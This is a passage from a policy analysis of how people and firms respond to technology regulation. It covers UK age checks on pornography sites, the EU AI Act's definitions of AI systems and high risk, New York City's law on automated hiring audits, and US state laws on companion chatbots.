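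It is harder to tell where the visitors went. The figures come from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, and a British user on a VPN can disappear from its UK count, so some of the 47% may never have left. Adults in Britain could also prove their age and carry on, which most Americans blocked from Pornhub could not do. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) records more than 69 million completed age checks in the second half of 2025 on 32 services, including social media and dating apps.

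Early reports suggested that users rushed to sites without checks. According to BetaNews' *Age verification laws are killing web traffic*, the Washington Post examined 90 of the largest adult sites and found that the 14 without age checks had all gained UK traffic over the previous year. But a full-year comparison includes growth from before the rule, and a list of large sites may favor those that have recently grown.

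Ofcom later followed 58 sites from April 2025 to January 2026. Traffic fell sharply at sites that introduced checks and stayed broadly stable at those that never did. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, by 8% to 365%, and the largest percentage gains were at sites that had started with very little traffic. This is good evidence that some people moved to sites without checks, but it can't show what share of British visitors did, because those who left may have spread across thousands of small sites that Ofcom did not follow.

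Ofcom also has some of the direct evidence on children that the American research lacks. Between October 2025 and March 2026, it tracked devices used by a panel of children aged 8 to 14. In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography site, and half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Most visits lasted less than 10 seconds, which suggests that many children reached an age check and left.

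Five children visited adult sites both in this study and in an earlier one, which took place before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in the earlier study and 25 different sites in the later one. Five children are far too few to estimate a rate, but the boy's browsing looks like displacement, or at least an attempt at it.

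Critics in the United States had feared the same move to many small sites, but Brown and colleagues did not find it. Enforcement may explain the difference. American users who left Pornhub could go to XVideos, which was large and familiar and did not check ages. In Britain the ten most popular sites have all introduced checks, so people who want to avoid checks must try less popular sites. Among the 200 or so most popular sites, about 90% of those with the most traffic check ages, compared with a quarter or fewer of those with the least. Sites without checks are easy to find. When Ofcom searched Google for general pornography terms in May 2026, a third of the first-page results led to sites that neither checked ages nor blocked UK visitors.

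Starting with the biggest sites is sensible because they reach the most children. It probably reduces the number of people who move (*m* in the harm formula), but those who still move may end up somewhere worse, which would raise *u*.

Ofcom has since acted against smaller sites too. By July 2026, it had opened investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73% of these had either introduced age checks or blocked UK visitors. It had also fined seven providers up to £1.35 million each. On September 4, it fined another provider £730,000, and the site introduced age checks and blocked UK visitors (Ofcom, 2026). The latest round, reported on November 30, fined four porn companies a further £875,000 in total (Ferguson, 2026).

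A site with an age check may still not comply with the law. On September 23, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's owner, Aylo, had met its duty to keep children from seeing pornography.

### What carries over to chatbots

The American results suggest that regulators considering a chatbot rule should first ask how many people already use chatbots whose sellers will ignore it. With adult sites, existing use of sites that ignored the age-check laws mattered more than anything users did in response to those laws.

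The 20% displacement share is a much weaker guide. Brown and colleagues studied a market with close substitutes and easy ways around the restriction. Free video sites are much alike, and a person who switches loses little. Companion chatbots are less interchangeable, as some of the Chinese users who tried to rebuild theirs found. Memory and attachment tie a user to one character, and a rival's model may also give noticeably worse replies, so more people might quit or try to keep the original product.

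A VPN does not always let people keep using the original product, though, because it only gets around restrictions that depend on location. It might work against a state rule such as New York's age checks for chatbots, if sellers apply the rule only to people who appear to be in New York. It would not help with a restriction based on the user's age, such as the companion app Character.AI's cutoff for minors, or with a product that its maker has withdrawn.

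Displacement could be much larger if people couldn't use VPNs to get around the checks. Of the 20 hours that left restricted adult sites, half moved elsewhere and half stopped. If the 30 hours that continued through VPNs had split the same way, the displacement share would have been 50% instead of 20%. People who go to the trouble of using a VPN are probably keener than average, so more than half of their hours might have moved.

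Displacement between chatbots will also be harder to measure. Comscore classifies websites as adult or not, so the researchers could treat a minute on any adult site as the same kind of use. A minute on ChatGPT might be spent on homework or on a conversation with a simulated partner, and a record of site visits doesn't show which. An open-weight model running on someone's own computer produces no site visits.

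## The EU AI Act's definitions of an AI system and of high risk

US age-check laws cover a website if more than about a third of its material is sexual, which someone can at least try to count. The EU AI Act regulates software according to how it works and what its maker intends it for, and both are easier to dispute than a share of content.

The Act's strictest duties short of a ban apply to "high-risk AI systems." They fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. Among other things, a provider has to manage the system's risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. A product must pass two gates before any of this applies:

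1. It must be an AI system as Article 3(1) defines one.
2. It must be high-risk under Article 6. Some systems qualify as safety components of products, such as lifts or medical devices, that already need an independent safety assessment. Others qualify because their intended purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include hiring, education, policing and migration.

Few products meet both the Act's definition of an AI system and its definition of high risk. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act.

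### From a list of techniques to "infers"

The Commission's first proposal, in 2021, defined AI by the methods used to build it. An annex listed machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, statistical approaches, and search and optimization methods. Software built with any of these was an AI system if it produced outputs such as predictions or recommendations for goals that people had set. This definition clearly covered statistical scoring tools, but it also covered a great deal of ordinary software.

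During the negotiations, legislators dropped the list and took most of their new wording from the definition of AI used by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. In the final text, an AI system is machine-based, has some autonomy, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions, recommendations, predictions or content. Meinel, Baum and colleagues (2026) trace this history in *What are AI systems?* and argue that the new definition is too vague to settle real cases.

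A lot depends on the word "infers," because the rest of the definition excludes little. Autonomy means only some independence from human control, and software that turns a person's input into a recommendation by itself has enough. A system "may" adapt after release, so adapting is optional. The Commission explains inference partly by citing "logic-based" approaches. This is of limited help because all computer programs use logic, as Linklaters' *EU*, a law firm's briefing on the guidelines, points out.

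### What the guidelines exclude, and the COMPAS objection

The Act's preamble excludes software that follows rules written solely by people. In its guidelines, the Commission gives examples of what else stays outside:

- basic data processing, such as a spreadsheet or a search for every customer who bought a certain product last month;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that compares moves with a fixed scoring formula;
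- very simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average;
- systems that speed up or approximate established optimization methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods."

The last item is the hardest to interpret. Logistic regression estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of factors, and organizations have long used it to predict who will repay a loan or commit another crime. The passage could exclude regression itself from the definition, or only software that speeds up such calculations. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission treats learning from labeled examples as an AI technique, and a regression fitted to past cases learns this way. The Commission also suggests that long-established use can be a sign of basic data processing, though a method's age has little to do with how it affects people. The guidelines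 are not binding, so the question will stay open until the EU's Court of Justice answers it.

Meinel and colleagues use the example of COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, to argue that technically simple software can still produce high-risk outcomes. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a linear formula with two inputs, a defendant's age and number of past convictions, predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did. Annex III covers AI systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. But if a formula like this is not an AI system, a police force could use it without meeting any of the high-risk duties, and a person with a bad score would be no better off than if an AI system had produced it.

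Meinel and colleagues also warn of regulatory arbitrage, especially where rule-based software contains the results of machine learning. Suppose a company trains a model on past cases, reads off the weights, and has a programmer enter them as a fixed table of points. The finished program only adds up points, so the company could describe it as rule-based. This argument should fail, because the rules did not come from people alone and the definition depends partly on how a system was built. But an inspector who saw only the finished table might not know where the points came from. Meinel and colleagues would rather identify AI systems by their "limited controllability" than by their technical complexity.

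### The case for a narrow definition

If the definition covered all software, an employer's spreadsheet that gives applicants two points for a driving license would be a high-risk system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and raise development costs by up to 17%. Spending anything close to that on the spreadsheet would make no sense, since anyone who opens it can see what it does.

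A narrow definition may also push some buyers toward a better substitute. A court can read a rule that subtracts five points for a gap in employment, and a rejected applicant can challenge it. The weights inside a neural network are much harder to interpret. If a buyer replaces an opaque model with readable rules, the substitute may do less harm (*u* below *h* in the harm formula), even though it gets less scrutiny under the Act. EU laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to it. But this benefit depends on someone being allowed to read the rules, and the company behind COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret.

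Linklaters suggests that the gray area may not matter much in practice, because the sophisticated technology needed for heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI. That is probably right for recognizing faces in a crowd, but less convincing for scoring people, where short formulas can do well. The narrow definition therefore makes sense for most software but is hardest to defend for tools like COMPAS.

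### How a system becomes high-risk

For the uses in Annex III, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This seems to encourage providers to relabel their systems, and the Commission has tried to limit that. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a line in the terms of service ruling out high-risk uses is not enough to avoid the classification if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. A general-purpose product also counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

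Annex III is a closed list. The Commission can add a use without the full legislative process, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the use is at least as risky as those already listed. Cabral, in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act*, argues that the lists give businesses less certainty than they seem to, and that a general test of risk would have protected people better. Companion chatbots illustrate the gap in protection, because none of the eight areas plainly fits a chatbot that forms a relationship with a user by text. The Commission probably could not close this gap by itself.

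### The exception for narrow and preparatory tasks

Even a system with a listed purpose can escape. Under Article 6(3), a provider may treat it as not high-risk if it is intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing a draft;
- detect patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
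- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

The provider decides whether the exception applies, without needing an authority's prior approval. Meeting one of the four conditions is enough, so the provider does not also have to show that the system is safe. The provider must record its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can later check the classification, order the provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules.

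The exception for systems that do not materially influence decisions does not cover systems that profile people. The Act uses the definition in EU data protection law, under which profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A system that evaluates a person supplies part of the judgment behind a decision, so it makes sense not to let its provider argue that the system has little influence.

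In the Commission's examples, an employer that uses AI to look for bias in anonymized records of past hiring can rely on the exception. But if the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who made the decisions, it is high-risk, even though it doesn't profile the job applicants.

### Three ways to rank job applicants

Suppose an employer wants software to rank 500 job applicants. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, so whether the Act classes the software as high-risk depends on how it works and whether the exception applies.

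| How the software ranks applicants | Is it an AI system? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained on past hires scores each CV | Yes, because it learned from data how to score | Yes, because it profiles applicants |
| A program awards points under hand-written rules | Probably not, if people wrote every rule | No, because the duties cover only AI systems |
| A trained model ranks applicants, and its provider says that it only prepares a recruiter's decision | Yes, because it learned from data how to rank | Yes, because it still evaluates each applicant |

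The hand-written rules could do much the same harm as the model. A rule that subtracts points for career gaps, for example, would count against many women who took time off to raise children. A program built on such rules might still count as an AI system under the Act, because the Commission includes expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded. The guidelines do not make clear where the line falls between a simple table of points, which is probably outside the definition, and a large program that reasons from recruiters' expertise, which is probably inside it.

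A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category by claiming that its model only prepares a decision. In the European Commission's examples, a tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because the rankings are a primary input to their decisions. Splitting the tool into modules that are each harmless alone does not avoid the category either, since the Commission's draft treats a combined configuration as one system. To qualify for the exception, the software has to do less. For example, it could organize information from CVs in a database for recruiters to search, or schedule interviews.

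An employer probably couldn't avoid the Act's definition of an AI system by relabeling a ranking model, but probably could by replacing the model with hand-written rules. Employers might not want to switch, because fixed rules handle free text badly and someone has to keep them up to date.

A recruiter could more easily paste the CVs into a general-purpose chatbot. If the chatbot's provider has consistently excluded hiring as a use, the chatbot itself may not be high-risk. An employer that uses it for hiring anyway can take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The Act therefore formally covers this use, but most employers would not expect to be treated as AI providers, and an authority would have trouble finding out what a recruiter had typed. If the employer had previously paid for a compliant hiring tool, switching to the chatbot without meeting those duties would be displacement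 through noncompliance.

### Reading moods from voices and from text

The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data about their bodies or movements, such as their face, voice or heartbeat. Annex III makes emotion recognition systems high-risk, but the Act bans them in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

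Inferring mood from text falls outside the definition of emotion recognition. In the Commission's draft, the rhythm of someone's typing is biometric data but the words they type are not. Call center software that detects anger in customers' voices is therefore high-risk, while software that detects anger in their written messages is not. A text-based companion chatbot is likewise not specifically classified as high-risk, even though months of intimate messages may reveal at least as much about a user's mood as the sound of their voice. The chatbot could become high-risk if it inferred emotions from voice or video calls.

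The Commission justifies the stricter treatment by saying that emotion recognition is intrusive and that its scientific basis is doubtful, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Much of this also applies to text. But people usually have more control over their words than over their faces, and a definition that included text could cover every program that sorts product reviews by whether the customer was happy.

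Employers who switch to text do not necessarily escape regulation. Annex III also lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior, so software that infers moods from staff messages could still be high-risk, but it would no longer be banned.

### Three tiers of avoision

Yew and colleagues sort the ways in which firms might obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose into three tiers:

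- Scope: a firm arranges its product so that the Act does not apply at all. It could have a person pass on a model's advice, or wrap a learned model in ordinary rule-based software. It could also run the model outside the EU and have someone there use the output to make decisions that affect people inside.
- Exemptions: a firm fits its work into an exemption, such as those for scientific research and open-source AI. It could structure commercial work as research, for example, knowing that some of the resulting data might find its way into products.
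- Categories: a firm accepts that the Act applies but aims for lighter duties. A company selling to schools could present its product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education. A model's developer could pick benchmarks that make it look less capable, or keep its training below the compute threshold. A business customer could adapt a high-risk system with prompts instead of retraining it, and argue that it had not modified the system enough to become a provider.

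These moves are hypotheses about conduct that would be lawful, contrary to the Act's purpose and worth the money. Yew and colleagues found "little documentation" of such conduct in practice and rely mostly on precedents from other fields. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified. Chrysler designed a 2001 car so that US environmental rules would treat it as a light truck. These cases make avoision of the AI Act plausible, but they don't show how common it will be.

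Some of the moves look weak. Having a person pass on a model's advice should not take a system out of scope, because the definition expressly includes recommendations. Presenting a school product as general-purpose could backfire, since the 2026 draft treats general-purpose products as high-risk unless their providers consistently exclude high-risk uses. Placing a decision-maker abroad is harder to judge. The Act's preamble extends the rules to output that a foreign company intends for use in the EU, but the company could argue that only a human decision reached anyone there.

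### New dates and the evidence so far

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force. It postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For safety components and other regulated products, it moved the date from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. The preamble of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponements to late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

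Providers that rely on the Article 6(3) exception will still have to register. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping this duty, but the final law keeps it and only reduces the information providers must submit. They must still document their reasoning before they put a system on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it.

The Act applies its high-risk duties to a system that was on the market before a cutoff date only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. This gives vendors a reason to keep selling old designs to private employers, who get a substitute that doesn't need to be relabeled.

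There is little evidence from 2026 that anyone has made the moves Yew and colleagues describe. Their paper offers two earlier hints, neither of them strong. They point out that companies already offer products for education that are described as general-purpose AI, but doing so would make commercial sense without the Act. They also note that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed AI policies that would cover only AI that is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Workday is trying to influence where lawmakers put a boundary, but this does not show that any buyer or seller has crossed one.

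The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because buyers have little reason to leave a regulated product before the duties begin. The ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2, 2025, so it is a better place to look. A researcher could check whether vendors that used to analyze employees' voices or faces now offer to analyze their messages instead, and whether their customers made the same switch.

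The EU database may eventually help reveal avoision in hiring tools. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's high-risk chapter, which include the classification rules, so the database will probably contain few exempted systems before December 2027. Even then, a large number of registrations would not prove avoision, because many hiring tools perform only minor tasks. Stronger evidence would be a product that ranked applicants in 2026 but was registered in 2028 as one that merely organizes their CVs. The database would not include an employer that had replaced its model with hand-written rules.

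## New York City's law on automated hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect on July 5, 2023. Unlike the EU AI Act, it covers software that ranks job applicants only if the employer gives the software's output enough weight. Employers judge for themselves whether they do, so they can move outside the law's scope without changing products.

### What the law requires

An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city has three duties, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026):

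- pay an independent auditor to test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity;
- publish a summary of the results on its website;
- tell candidates that it uses the tool and what the tool assesses.

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The women's selection rate is 0.4 and the men's is 0.5, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still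 apply.

Employers have to offer candidates an alternative assessment only if some other law requires one, for example because of a disability, as Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance*. DLA Piper overstates this when it describes the notice as telling candidates of a right to "opt out."

The law places all of these duties on the employer rather than the vendor that built the tool, partly because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

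### "Substantially assist or replace"

The statute covers software derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation. An employer must also use that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making," in the wording quoted by Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*. In ordinary English, a score that a recruiter reads alongside a résumé might well "substantially assist." In its final rule, DCWP (2023) gave the phrase a narrower meaning. An employer is covered only if it does one of three things:

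1. It relies solely on the tool's output.
2. It gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
3. It uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

The final rule also widened the technical half of the definition. An earlier draft covered only techniques refined through cross-validation or training and testing data, and DCWP dropped that condition, according to Mondaq's *NYC Issues Final Regulations on Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*. But covering more software had little effect if employers could still say they didn't rely on it. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no product that fully replaced human decisions in hiring, so in practice the law's scope depended on what "substantially assist" meant.

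A score meets the second test if it ranks first among the criteria, regardless of how much it matters. Suppose three employers buy the same software and use its score as follows.

| Employer | Weight on the score | Weight on everything else | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | Interview 35%, work sample 25% | Yes, because the score weighs most |
| B | 40% | Interview 60% | No, unless the score overrules the interviewer |
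| C | 11% | Nine other criteria, just under 10% each | Yes, because the score weighs most |

A and B give the score the same weight, but only A needs an audit. C also needs one, although the score hardly affects its decisions. Someone who applied to both A and B would be assessed by the same software each time, but the law would protect them only in their application to A, and they would have no way of knowing why.

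Few employers record their weights this clearly, and recruiters may not follow the weights their employers state. In Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, a September 2023 article for the Cybersecurity Law Report, the lawyer K.C. Halm considers a tool that discards most applications and leaves 30 for people to read. The employer has arguably relied on the tool alone to reject the others, which would bring it back under the law. Another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, says that recruiters often do not read all of the lowest-ranked applications. If Halm is right, the law covers many employers that believe it doesn't apply to them.

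### Why vendors and employers wanted a narrow definition

Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments that DCWP received on its last draft, in January 2023. Vendors and hiring platforms generally called the law too broad and onerous. One platform wanted its own staff to do the audits, and one vendor objected to giving candidates ten days' notice. Civil society commenters, including some of these researchers, often asked the city to delete the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. The city kept the condition, as industry commenters wanted.

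The law affected vendors even though it gave them no duties. Audits require data that vendors often hold, and auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted handing over proprietary or sensitive information. Vendors could also lose customers. Josh Zywien of Paradox.ai, which automates parts of recruiting, worried that clients' legal teams would eventually say "No AI at all, just full stop," according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*.

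Employers probably worried less about compiling the statistics than about publishing them. Large companies already compile hiring statistics by race and sex under fair employment laws, but a rejected applicant's lawyer can use a published ratio below 0.8 against them.

Employers also had a fair complaint that small samples make the ratios unreliable. Morgan Stanley's audit covered 263,064 applications, and no ratio was below 0.903. The Hartford, an insurer, audited two jobs with about 140 applications each, and some groups with fewer than ten candidates had ratios as low as 0.33. The audit included a warning that such ratios "may be volatile or meaningless." In a group of eight, one more success raises the selection rate by 12.5 percentage points. This is a good argument for larger samples, but a weak one for exempting a tool because its score counts for less than an interview. The rules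 already let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The drawback is that most of the ratios left out in the audits that Wright and colleagues read were for Indigenous groups.

### What a search of 391 employers found

Wright and colleagues looked for audits and notices a few months after the law took effect. They started with employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, then added leading internship providers and companies from an earlier pilot search. They removed employers based far from New York or with no US presence, then randomly selected 391 of the remaining 511. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, a total of 155 students searched the employers' websites and job listings as an applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer.

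The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. They did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants. The sample also leaned toward professional work, so it provides little evidence about hiring in warehouses or restaurants.

It is tempting to read 18 out of 391 as a compliance rate of 5%, but nobody knows how many of the 391 had to publish anything. A missing audit could mean any of the following:

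- The employer had no such tool, or had one and gave its score too little weight. Either is lawful.
- The employer was covered but had not heard of the law, was still looking for an auditor, or had an audit and withheld it. If it was using the tool, it was breaking the law.
- The employer had published an audit where the students didn't find it.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it. They emailed the employers a survey, and 26 completed it. Of these, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and two supplied audits that the students had missed. The 23 answers help show how employers read the law, but those who thought they were breaking it had little reason to reply.

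There is better evidence that some employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits fell below 0.8, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below that threshold. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. This noncompliance is rational because the fine for not publishing is modest and uncertain, while a bad ratio could help someone win much more in a discrimination case.

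Published audits remained rare after 2023. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure noncompliance.

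### The Comptroller's audit and what the city has done since

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, can demand records that students can't. In a December 2, 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective."

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and had received two, according to Hoodline (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 helpline by calling with complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of these calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to take the complaint to the employer. Even a working helpline might not have brought in many complaints, because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved.

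DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies posted the results. The difference shows that DCWP's reviews were poor, but it can't be used to estimate how many employers ignored the law, because all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. Because DCWP was checking companies that had published audits, other employers had one more reason not to publish one.

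Wright and colleagues had thought that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power but rarely used it. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, promising to route complaints properly and to ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the violations that the Comptroller's staff had identified. Without that process, DCWP can learn little about the employers that published nothing.

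DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the agency more money, more staff and a research division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, though it gives at least as much attention to pricing and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's strategy for AI stresses enforcing existing laws. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). A separate bill, introduced in May 2026, would create an office with its own online complaint portal.

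Tougher enforcement would reach employers that hide the fact that the law covers them, but not employers that its definition leaves out. Employers can properly say that they are not covered as long as human managers play the predominant role, according to *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. State legislators have proposed bills to change that.

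### Whether employers changed how they hire

No available research shows that employers switched tools or added nominal human review because of the law. There is some testimony that employers reacted in other ways, most of it from lawyers and auditors describing unnamed clients.

Paul White, who audits companies' employment practices, told Fleischer-Black that several clients shelved their audits after the final rule came out in April 2023, saying that people were already involved enough in their decisions. The rule may have reassured them more than it surprised them, since DCWP (2022) had included the "rely solely" test in its draft the previous December. White's account doesn't establish how the clients actually made their decisions. This was a coverage gap if people really made them, but noncompliance if recruiters mostly followed the score. It would be avoision only if the clients had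 added a reviewer for show, and White does not describe any who did.

A few employers apparently gave up the software. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Michael Schulman, an employment lawyer, told Columbia News Service that people had described "foregoing use of AI processes, even though they were previously using it." Kumarasamy heard companies discuss the same step but didn't know whether they took it. These accounts are the closest this case comes to evidence of displacement. The substitute is a person reading résumés, and no law requires employers to audit human reviewers for bias or publish the results.

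It is unclear whether that substitute is worse. Some of Schulman's clients feared that without AI they would fall back on alumni associations and word of mouth, which in investment banking and private equity have not produced diverse candidates. But the journalist Hilke Schellmann describes a hiring tool that marked applicants down for having the word "women's" on their résumés. The law requires employers to measure bias but not to reduce it, so it may do little for applicants at the employers that comply. In the harm formula, *c* may therefore be barely lower than *h*, and even a slightly worse substitute could matter.

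Vendors probably have records that would largely settle whether employers responded to the law with real human review. Many vendors serve the same employer in New York and in other cities, so recruiters elsewhere can serve as a comparison group. If the review was real, recruiters in New York should have departed from the software's rankings more often after July 2023 than recruiters elsewhere did. If it was nominal, their choices should have followed the rankings as closely as before.

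## State laws on companion chatbots

Whether a state's companion chatbot law covers a product depends on what the product can do, what its seller offers it for, and whether it comes inside another service. New York City's hiring law depends more on use, since it covers a tool only if an employer gives its output enough weight. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve companion chatbot laws that states had passed by September 1, 2026. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI system and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Ten add protections for minors, and several restrict claims to provide therapy. But the laws define the chatbots they cover differently, so a product can be covered in one state but not another.

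### Who California's SB 243 covers

California's law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs," including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several conversations. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), has three exceptions:

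- a bot used only for customer service, business operations, internal research, technical assistance, or "productivity and analysis related to source information";
- a video game character that can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct;
- a stand-alone voice device, such as a smart speaker, that acts as an assistant, does not sustain a relationship and is unlikely to provoke an emotional response.

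Lawyers disagree about whether California's companion chatbot law covers general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The law firm ZwillGen reads it broadly in *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025). On its reading, a chatbot only has to be capable of meeting social needs, and the seller's purpose doesn't matter, unlike under the EU AI Act. ZwillGen argues that the law probably applies if a user can prompt a model to act like a person and carry on a conversation. Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* describes a narrower category of chatbots that are "designed" to engage users in ways that can meet social or emotional needs. On that reading, the law might not cover a chatbot built to draft emails and explain homework.

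The broad reading fits the text better, because the word "designed" does not appear in the definition. The exceptions also support it, since legislators would hardly have needed to exclude customer service bots if the definition covered only products built for companionship. The best argument for the narrow reading is that the definition requires a chatbot to sustain a relationship "across multiple interactions," which a chatbot that forgets everything between conversations arguably can't do. But many general-purpose chatbots remember their users.

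California's legislature seems to have ChatGPT in mind too. On September 10, 2026, the governor signed a second law, SB 1119, titled "Companion chatbots: children's safety." It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. The law sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). It amends SB 243's list of duties and adds a new chapter, but does not change the section containing SB 243's definition (LegiScan, 2026, *CA SB1119*). A court would not have to interpret the 2025 definition in light of a 2026 law, so the dispute remains open.

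SB 243 itself imposes light duties. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, show a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Few people would leave a chatbot they liked over these reminders. The new time limits and parental alerts give teenagers more reason to look for alternatives.

### New York's two definitions

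New York has both a narrow definition of companion chatbots and a very broad one. The narrow one, in its 2025 law on AI companions, refers to a chatbot's ability to remember a user's history or start conversations unprompted, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. A cable industry group prefers this definition to California's, which it considers too broad, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis.

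S9051B, which the governor signed on October 28, 2026, is broader than either. It covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface "that provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs." The text, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), exempts systems offered solely for customer service, or for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance," but only if they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that businesses use internally. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) cautions that no court or regulator has yet applied the law to general-purpose chatbots. Even so, the law as written very likely covers ChatGPT.

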